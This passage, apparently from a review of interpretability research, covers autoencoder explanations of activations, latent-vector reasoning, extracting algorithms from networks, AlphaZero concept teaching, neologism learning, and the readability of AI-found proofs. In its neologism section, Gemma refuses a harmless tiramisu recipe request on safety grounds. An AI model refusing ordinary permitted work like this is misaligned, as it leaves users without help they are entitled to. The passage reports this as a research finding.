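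The individual statements are much less reliable. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a passage's theme were true, but only 24% of claims about specific details were. An Alignment Forum post, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, raises a more basic problem by comparing two systems for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained in the normal way and one that started from deliberately false summaries. Their reconstruction scores were almost equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6% of the normal system's claims about the text were true, compared with 0.7% of the other's.

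They suspect that a few correct words account for most of the reconstruction score. Even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and a system trained only on the paragraph about that word scored 0.67. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the other sentences are true.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested whether these methods help to predict behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked how likely the edit was to change the response. Access to activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders (which break activations into features) did not improve its predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature that the edit changed and the behaviour. But for edits that changed the response, the natural language autoencoder's text described the feature as causing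 the behaviour only 0.6% of the time. The same kinds of tools have helped to uncover behaviours that researchers trained into a model, so the negative result may be specific to naturally occurring behaviour.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model can work through intermediate steps without writing them as words. Normally, it uses the last layer's output vector to choose one token, which becomes its next input. A method called Coconut skips this choice and feeds the vector itself back in. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that this is appealing because a vector could hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written word commits the model to one.

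Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied Coconut and a related method, CODI, in two small models that used six such vectors per problem. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any of the vectors. So the models evidently didn't need to search many paths at once to solve the puzzles, although earlier researchers had interpreted the vectors as such a search.

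The vectors did matter on arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each one into the ten vocabulary tokens it matched best and looked for the steps of a correct solution. In one problem, a person solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The vectors decoded to 30 (the minutes spent on crosswords), then 40 (the minutes spent on sudokus), then 70 (the total). For problems the models got right, the vectors decoded to a full solution 65 to 93% of the time, depending on the model.

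That search requires knowing the correct steps in advance. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a method that proposes steps from the decoded tokens, then changes the numbers in the problem and checks whether the tokens change to match. It found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. They conclude that current models of this type mostly follow steps people would recognise. But both methods of training these models use written solutions, so a model that learned to reason in vectors without them might be harder to decode.

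Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, caution against assuming that the steps decoded from a model are the method it uses. They trained a comparison model that used fixed placeholder tokens in place of Coconut's vectors, so it could not feed its intermediate results back in. This model also showed the patterns that earlier work had interpreted as a search. On arithmetic, the comparison model's states decoded to correct intermediate results more often overall than CODI's did.

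Removing the vectors shows more directly whether they matter. Without them, Coconut's arithmetic accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%, while accuracy on a logic task hardly changed. One variant of Coconut, trained with its lessons partly out of order, scored 39.1% on arithmetic without its vectors and 30.8% with them. So the vectors often contribute to the answer, but decoding a 40 from one of them doesn't prove that the model added that 40 to 30. To show that, researchers would have to change the 40 inside the vector and see whether the total changed with it.

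## Can a network's computation be written out as an algorithm people can follow?

The computation of some small networks can be written out as an algorithm people can follow. Researchers have trained transformers on a single task, worked out the algorithm in their weights, and shown that almost nothing else in the network affects the answer. For full-sized language models, they have produced only outlines, each identifying which parts of the network handle which steps of one simple kind of problem. Arithmetic is a difficult case because language models may add numbers by combining many narrow rules, and it is unclear whether a list of such rules amounts to an algorithm.

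### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113. A clock face does the same with 12, so five hours after nine is two o'clock. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through them it could also add the pairs it had never seen.

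To describe its method, let p be the modulus and let w = 2πk/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The network first turns each number a into the angle wa, storing its cosine and sine. It then combines the two angles using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

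cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

A cosine is largest, at 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which is exactly when c is the right answer. The network needs no separate step to check whether the sum has gone past p, because a full turn brings the angle back to where it was.

Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 3 becomes 154.3°, with cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434. The number 6 becomes 308.6°, with cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. The identities give a cosine of −0.223 and a sine of 0.975 for the sum, which is an angle of 102.9°, or two steps. The scores are:

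| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The network picks 2, which is the remainder of 9 divided by 7.

With p = 113, a single frequency separates neighbouring answers badly. If k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network gets around this by adding up several waves:

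score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where αₖ is the weight of each wave. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer that is off by one would score about −2.

They tested this account against the network. The weighted sum of five waves explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing them with their formulas did not change the network's accuracy. In the strongest test, they erased parts of the scores. Erasing any one of the five frequencies made the network clearly worse, while erasing everything else lowered its error by 70%.

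Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers see it form. At each stage of training, they measured how well the network would do with only the five frequencies. Its performance on this measure began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the data, although the full network failed on unseen pairs until about 9,400. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as the setting where such measures have been demonstrated most completely.

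Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and covers one task, which the network solves with one circuit. Other networks can solve the same task differently, for example with the "Pizza" algorithm that *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) mentions.

### A programming language for transformers

A formula is a good description of addition, but for tasks like sorting or copying, a program is easier to follow. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer. The operation "select" decides which positions in the text each position should read from, and "aggregate" collects the values found there. Together they do the work of an attention layer. Other operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. This program reverses a string:

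```
opposite = length - indices - 1
match    = select(indices, opposite, ==)
output   = aggregate(match, tokens)
```

For the string "cat", the indices are 0, 1 and 2, so "opposite" is 2, 1 and 0. The first position takes "t" from the last, the middle position keeps "a", and the last takes "c" from the first.

RASP allows only operations that can run at all positions in parallel, as a transformer's do. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes the language as a human-readable way to specify a transformer's weights, and the tool Tracr can translate RASP programs into actual weights. But this shows only that a transformer could run the program. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the translated networks often have more layers than they need, far longer vectors than ordinary transformers, and all-or-nothing attention.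 Training may also produce a different computation. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that when the inventors of RASP trained transformers to reverse strings, the attention only partly matched their program.

### Turning trained networks back into programs

Converting trained weights into a program is harder. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) did this for small transformers trained in the normal way. They first rewrote each network in a dialect of RASP, with separate lines for every path that information can take through the layers. The rewritten version is exact if the network's normalisation steps can be replaced by simpler linear ones, but the version for a network with four layers and four attention heads per layer had 16,201,616 lines.

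They then delete lines as long as the program still reproduces the network's output, and replace learned tables of numbers with standard operations where they can. They count the program as a success if it matches the network on at least 90% of inputs.

The network with 16 million lines had learned to name the most frequent token in a string, and its final program had three lines. The program calculates each token's share of the string, uses the shares as scores, and outputs the token with the highest score. Another network had learned to copy a list with no repeated tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its program first labels each position with the token before it. To continue after writing 23, it finds the position labelled 23 and outputs the token there, which is 6. A person could follow either program with pencil and paper.

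Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150:

| | Tasks where the network handled longer inputs | Of these, turned into a program | Tasks where it did not | Of these, turned into a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Artificial languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

They take this as evidence that networks that generalise to longer inputs often run simple programs, while the others rely on something more complicated. The claim about the others is less certain. The three failed algorithmic tasks were copying strings with repeated symbols, deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s, and adding binary numbers. The addition network got only half of its sums right even at the lengths it had trained on, so it had no working method to extract.

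Six other networks are more informative because they were at least 99.4% accurate on short inputs but did badly on long ones. Huang and colleagues looked for programs that matched these networks on short inputs only, and found them for three of the six. For the other three, simplifying the normalisation steps was enough to remove nearly all agreement with the original network, so the method can fail even when a network is almost perfect on familiar inputs.

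A network may have a readable algorithm even if the method fails to extract it. The researchers extracted programs from networks that checked brackets nested up to 2, 4 or 12 deep, but not from the depth-3 network, although it was perfectly accurate. It would be odd if only that network had no simple procedure.

The line counts also make some programs look more readable than they are. In the published programs, standard operations replaced 34% of the "select" steps and 19% of the MLP steps. The remaining steps contain learned tables or functions, which a person has to interpret from plots.

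Researchers can also train a network to be easy to translate from the start. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) keep each intermediate result as a separate number instead of mixing them all in one vector. Each attention head is restricted to a single position, and each small MLP unit normally receives only two numbers. The network's soft choices gradually become definite during training. A program can then search for the pattern behind each head, such as "read the previous position", and for a formula that fits each MLP unit. For one task, this produced working Python code that compares the last two bits.

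Code extracted this way can still be wrong. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes an extracted program that fails on an input of seven 4s, even though its training allowed such inputs. Accuracy could also drop as the choices hardened. But readable code makes such faults easier to trace. For a counting task, adding training examples with larger counts led to programs that were right on every input the researchers checked.

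In 2026, researchers also began asking language models to interpret networks' weights. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to build, repair or analyse small networks without any training and with at most 50 trial runs of a network. It succeeded in all 448 cases where the weights alone determine the answer, often using mathematics that a person can check. It had more trouble when the answer depended on how a network behaves on real data that it could not see, succeeding in 65 of the 126 such cases that asked for a property of a network. Of its 243 failures across all tasks, 241 involved trained weights.

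*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is more sceptical, describing a language model's reading of a network's weights as "local arithmetic plus priors". In an earlier experiment, a language model correctly named the game that a small network played, but the prompt had told it what each of the network's inputs represented. A language model's summary of a network therefore needs the same tests as a person's.

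### A logic problem inside a language model

Networks trained on one task have little else to do. A pretrained language model uses the same weights for everything, which makes any one procedure harder to isolate. *A Implies B* (2024) studied how Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B solve small logic problems like this one:

*If either A or B is true, then so is C. If D is true, then so is E. A and D are true, and B is false. Is C true?*

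After a few worked examples, the models write a short proof beginning "A is true". To get even the first letter right, a model has to find the rule about C, ignore the one about E, and choose the fact that makes C true. The researchers looked for the attention heads that do this and found four groups in all three models. These are typical heads from Gemma-2-9B:

| Group | Apparent job | Where a typical head directs its attention |
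|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Find the rule that the question is about | Over 85% on the conclusion of that rule |
| Rule-moving | Carry this information to where the answer begins | About 50% on the variable in the question |
| Fact-processing | Find the relevant fact | About 60% on the sentence stating it |
| Decision | Choose the first letter of the proof | About 80% on the correct letter |

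Attention patterns alone don't show what a head contributes, so the researchers also intervened. They ran Gemma-2-9B on a question about C, then on the same prompt with a question about E. Then they repeated the first run with all but 13 attention heads fixed at their values from the second, so only those 13 could respond to the question about C. The model's preference for the right first letter was still 94% as strong as normal. With every head fixed, it preferred the other question's answer just as strongly. When they also fixed any one of the four groups within the 13, the model either preferred the right letter only slightly or preferred the wrong one.

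This is close to a written strategy of finding the rule, finding the facts it needs, and then answering. But the 94% measures the strength of a preference for one letter, not the share of problems the circuit solves. The description also includes little about the logic. The researchers tested the two smaller models only on rules with "or", where a model could start the proof correctly by finding any true fact in the rule, without representing what "or" means. Gemma-2-27B also had to handle "and", and had extra heads that focused on the words "and" and "or".

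Here, the more accurate models were harder to interpret. The language models wrote correct proofs 70 to 86% of the time. Three-layer transformers trained only on these problems were nearly perfect, but they mixed the steps together, and part of the answer was present before the layers had finished processing the facts.

### Two accounts of arithmetic

Researchers have given two seemingly conflicting accounts of how language models add. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes a collection of neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as sums within a certain range or with a certain ending. Each neuron raises the scores of the numbers that fit its pattern, and the right answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns, without any one neuron computing it. The paper attributes most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic to these combined effects.

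Kantamneni and Tegmark describe something closer to modular addition. In their account, a model represents a number a by a itself and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T, for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The points form a helix because a keeps growing while the cosines and sines repeat. The model then uses the helix points for a and b to produce the point for a + b. Replacing a number's activations with the matching point on the helix preserved most of their effect on the answer.

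The two fractions are hard to compare because the first measures correct answers and the second measures how well a simplified number can replace the real one. In both cases, part of the behaviour remains unexplained.

The accounts are also easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose a neuron receives the angle for the sum with period 10 and outputs

max(0, cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.9).

If the sum ends in 5, the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.1. If it ends in 4 or 6, the cosine is about 0.81, so the output is zero, as it is for every other ending. Someone studying this neuron alone would call it a heuristic for sums ending in 5, while someone studying the whole layer would find a circle, and both would be right.

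The two accounts could still differ on how the model computes the angle for the sum. A rotation would work for any two numbers, while a set of heuristics might need separate neurons for separate pairs of digits, like the memorised table in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate exactly how the layers combine two helix points into one, so this part of the algorithm remains a hypothesis.

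### Do circuits describe a task?

The logic and arithmetic results both rely on finding a circuit, meaning the parts of a model that matter for a task. Two checks from 2026 suggest caution about what such a circuit means. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components were of little use for telling tasks apart, but circuits of individual neurons were much better. Disabling a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than disabling another task's, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

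They also found that the component circuits for all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B share 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads, one of which mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text. These parts may do general work that every task needs, so two tasks can share most of a circuit without using the same method. Earlier researchers had often taken such overlap as evidence of a shared algorithm.

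Addition was an exception. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani knocked out the components that only one of the two used. Knocking out the components specific to addition removed 95% of the models' accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For other tasks, knocking out the supposedly specific components reduced accuracy on the rest about as much as on the task itself, or more. Arithmetic may be an unusually good place to look for a separate mechanism.

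Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found the opposite problem, in which circuits look different but do the same thing. The models had to copy a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" they should write D. The researchers used five sets of tokens, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed. For each set, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

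The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, and the ones for rare tokens were larger. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent difference "phantom specialization", because the model may not be copying rare words by a different method. Connections found only with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also gave different circuits.

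To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests correctly showed that these networks used separate mechanisms. In the copying task, the tests did not rule out finer differences, such as between features inside one component.

This sort of problem can go unnoticed when researchers test a circuit using a common shortcut, which is to keep all the outgoing connections of each selected part, including ones that the search rejected. In this study, the shortcut raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

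The checks show that neither overlap nor difference between circuits is enough to determine whether two computations use the same algorithm. A program is a better description for this comparison because it states the rule, while a circuit only lists the heads. For example, the rule "find where this token appeared before and write the one that followed" applies wherever the token is and whichever heads carry it out.

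### Training for small circuits

One option is to train networks with fewer connections, since ordinary networks spread each computation over so many. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron connects to only a few others. The circuits for simple tasks in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predict text equally well.

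One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string. The complete procedure fits in two sentences, and the researchers could identify the connections that carry out each step.

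At a fixed size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger sparse models improve the trade-off between readability and capability, but the researchers found it hard to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than current language models have. Sparse models also need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability. The method shows that a network can learn readable procedures when training favors them, but not that the best models already use them.

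### Does a list of heuristics count?

If *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* is right and someone wrote down every heuristic a model uses to add, Huang and colleagues would probably not expect the result to be a short program. They suggest that some networks rely on heuristics for which no short program exists, and they treat a failed extraction as a finding about the network. But in their own results, three of the networks that failed on long inputs could still be turned into programs for short ones, so a method can be readable even if it only works on certain inputs.

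A list arguably counts as a strategy because each entry can be simple. The rule "If the sum ends in 5, favour numbers ending in 5" is easier to understand than a trigonometric identity. People also use lists when they reason. A child who adds by carrying, for example, relies on a memorised table to add single digits.

One objection is that a list may be too long to grasp or use, even if each line is simple, so it matters how far the list can be compressed. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and a list with a separate entry for each would only record the answers. But a table of 100 pairs of digits gives the last digit of every sum, and 20 ranges of ten numbers cover all the possible sums. The strategy of a model that used only these would fit in one sentence: it estimates which range the sum falls in, looks up the last digit, and chooses the number that fits both.

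Real neurons are messier. One neuron listed in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* has the labels "result is 005" and "result between 4 and 6". Of the ten numbers it favours most, three are ways of writing 5, but the others include 948, 891 and 349, which fit neither label. The one-sentence summary describes the model well if extra numbers like these cancel out across many neurons, but it leaves out part of what the model does if they affect the answers. Someone with the full list could check this by predicting which sums the model will get wrong, which the carrying method can't do because it always gives the right answer.

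## What happens when a model's strategy uses concepts people lack?

People can sometimes learn to apply a strategy that uses concepts they lack by studying examples, even when nobody can put the strategy into words. They can also invent a term for the missing concept. The evidence comes mainly from chess and mathematics, where people can check a move or a proof without knowing how a machine found it.

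The length of a description depends on the words available. Suppose a model picks 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 out of a list of numbers. The rule is easy to state with the word "prime", but someone who doesn't know the word might see only a list of special cases. An advanced model might use many concepts that people lack, so that its strategy looks to them like a mass of unrelated cases even though it is regular and effective. Even a long list of arithmetic heuristics might have a short description if we had the right concepts.

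### Finding new concepts in a chess program

The most direct test used AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

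They began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one 75 rating points stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, the search gives a preferred line of play and several worse ones. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of a worse one. The researchers looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values for which

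v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Such a vector points towards something that the good plan has more of than the bad one. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the sum small forces most of the entries in v to zero. (A vector of zeros also meets the condition as written, so a working version has to require some margin.)

Many of the resulting vectors stood for known ideas or fitted only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice:

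- **Can another program learn it?** For each vector, they collected other positions that met the same condition. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right move in these positions, on some of them and tested it on the rest. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. For the concepts they show, training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.
- **Is it new to people?** They recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a vector only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

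About 17 of every 1,000 vectors would pass both filters. The novelty test is indirect, because an idea that grandmasters know but rarely use could also pass it.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts. They first solved about four puzzles per concept. Then they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which puzzles belonged to which concept. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

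| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for those results and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain may well be real, but it is less certain than the paper suggests.

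In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn advance, then brought it back to the grandmaster's square. The detour helps because the advanced pawn weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a bad trade by the usual piece values, and still have the better position. This grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

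Teaching did not always work. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material. One grandmaster found the move AlphaZero chose in a puzzle before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. The grandmasters may have learned more than their scores show, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

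The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved by learning to expect quiet, surprising moves rather than by learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players of this strength already look for such moves. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions, a comparison the researchers did make when they taught the concepts to a program. With only four people, however, even a control group would have provided little evidence. The puzzles in the last phase may also have been easier by chance.

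Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, nobody has stated them. The paper describes one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and says it is not obvious what the examples of another have in common. A person might therefore be able to carry out a strategy without having an intelligible description of it.

It is unclear whether the method would work on language models. AlphaZero's search produces pairs of better and worse plans, while a language model normally produces one answer. Researchers could perhaps compare a language model's correct and incorrect attempts at the same problem instead. Language models also learn from human text, so they probably share more of our concepts than AlphaZero does, at least before they are rewarded in training for solving problems in any way that works.

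### Making up words

The grandmasters could learn the concepts without words because they are unusually good at learning from examples. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes coining new words instead. People would use some of these words to teach human concepts to a model and others to name the model's concepts.

One objection to coining new words for these concepts is that a long description in ordinary language should be enough. Supporters of new words accept that such a description may always be possible, but reply that people would struggle to talk about buildings if they had to define "house" each time, and could not form words like "houseboat". A new word also discourages people from assuming that the model's concept matches a human one. If researchers find a neuron that responds to positive reviews and call it a "sentiment neuron",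 they may forget that what it detects could differ from the human idea of sentiment.

In one experiment, researchers trained a new word to stand for what Gemma considers a good response, using the answers Gemma itself had scored highest and lowest as examples. When they used the word to ask for "extremely good" answers, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" answers. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Its idea of a bad answer may therefore include refusals, which people might not have guessed from the word "bad".

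Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on Gemma-3-4B. They add a word c to the model's vocabulary and put it in requests such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a c answer." Each request comes with a response y⁺ that shows the concept and an ordinary response y⁻ that does not. Training then looks for the input vector e of the new word that minimises the average of

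L(request, y⁺, y⁻),

where the loss L is low if the model finds y⁺ likely, both in itself and compared with y⁻. Only e changes. The rest of the network stays fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent.

They then ask the model what the word means. It answers a questionnaire of 12 items, such as what kind of responses the word describes, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condenses its replies into an instruction. To test this description, they put it into the prompt in place of the word and check whether it has the same effect. They also ask for synonyms and test those in the same way. These are the results for seven concepts, where 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples:

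| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The descriptions often work nearly as well as the words themselves, although the training examples never defined the words. But a description can work even if Gemma hasn't learned what the word means. If the word makes Gemma behave oddly while it answers the questionnaire, Gemini may just be describing that behavior. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

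Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. When asked for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced the average length of its answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4, so both models gave "lack" a meaning it does not have in English. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. In another case, asking for an "unrivaled" answer made Gemma more flattering.

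Part of this strangeness may come from the training procedure, which started each new vector as a copy of an existing word's vector. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms include "exact" and "precise". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms are "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which had much effect. These synonyms may reflect the starting vectors more than what training changed. "Lack" is harder to explain this way, although a person might guess that "a lack answer" should leave something out.

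All seven concepts already have ordinary names. A further experiment trained a word for something closer to a machine concept, responses that Gemini would rate as more probable than Gemma's usual ones. With this word, 67% of Gemma's responses met the standard, compared with 28% when the prompt gave five examples instead. People can therefore use a word to control something they could not easily describe. But the vector behind the word works only in the model that learned it, so researchers who wanted to use the word in another model would need a description that works there or would have to train the word again.

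### How readable are proofs found by AI?

In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis was that the time needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as cⁿ, for some fixed c greater than 1. According to Aaronson (2026), a theoretical computer scientist, OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose time grows roughly as

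exp(n / √(log n)),

which eventually falls below cⁿ for every such c. OpenAI's proof was machine-checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

People understood this result quickly. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), on the blog *Computational Complexity*, that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026). A week later, Cook reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

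Other proofs were harder to read. Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 372 results from an internal model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Roughly, the conjecture is that for certain systems of equations, it is computationally hard to find a solution that satisfies even 1% of the equations, although some solution satisfies 99%. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, read the proof the day it was released. In messages that her husband, Aaronson, published, she complained that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". The paper scattered its claims, cited irrelevant work and did not explain why it could use earlier results. She also called its central construction, a new kind of code, "some alien craziness".

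Most of these complaints are about the writing, and only the last is about an unfamiliar concept. About three weeks later, after studying the proof with colleagues and GPT-6 Astra, Moshkovitz was giving talks on it. By then she called the new code "Hadamard with a noise test", a name that combines terms specialists already knew. This is close to what Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose, except that a person found the name by studying the construction rather than by training a vector.

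Henry Yuen describes a milder case in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. An OpenAI proof extended a theorem he had published in 2016. He presumed the proof was correct because it reportedly had a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it. The proof began where his paper stopped, then used further techniques to get past the limits of his approach.

Concepts in a formal proof are easier to state in readable form than directions in a network's activations, which come without definitions. A formal proof has to define each new object in terms of earlier ones, so any concept in a Lean proof has an exact definition that people can in principle follow, however long it is.

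### Following a proof and knowing how the model found it

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis contains an algorithm for solving 3-SAT that people can read and teach, but the model followed some other procedure to discover it. The simpler proofs are no better evidence of that procedure, since people can shorten a proof by replacing the steps that led the model to it.

Another 2026 result shows that a strategy can be obscure even when the proof uses familiar concepts. A general-purpose OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjectured limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the mathematical tools already existed but had not been used on this problem. The model's main idea was to keep the scale fixed and move to richer and richer number systems. According to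 The Decoder, the mathematician Will Sawin wrote that it was not obvious to any human why this would work. Mathematicians can now check that the approach works, but they cannot learn from that check why the model tried it.

AI systems may succeed partly through persistence. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman told Scientific American that they can try all the known methods and pursue unpromising directions for longer than people would. This strategy is easy to understand, but nobody could carry it out by hand.

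We learn little more about a model's strategy from its prompt. OpenAI released the prompt behind one of its proofs, which included instructions to divide the work among up to 64 agents. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most of the text was there to make the model put in enough effort. A chain of thought might show which ideas the model tried and abandoned, but it could leave out why one of them seemed promising.

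One way to test whether people know a model's strategy is to have them predict which problems it will solve. Aaronson reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems. The model solved 372 of them, or roughly one in eleven. A mathematician could follow all of those proofs and still be unable to predict which problems the model would solve next.

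## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same algorithm?

Separately trained networks often arrive at the same general plan for a task but carry it out differently. Whether that counts as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The clearest evidence comes from small networks that add numbers and keep the remainder after division. These networks all give the right answers, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they use one method or several. Language models from different families seem to share a few simple steps, but models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text.

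### One method, many settings

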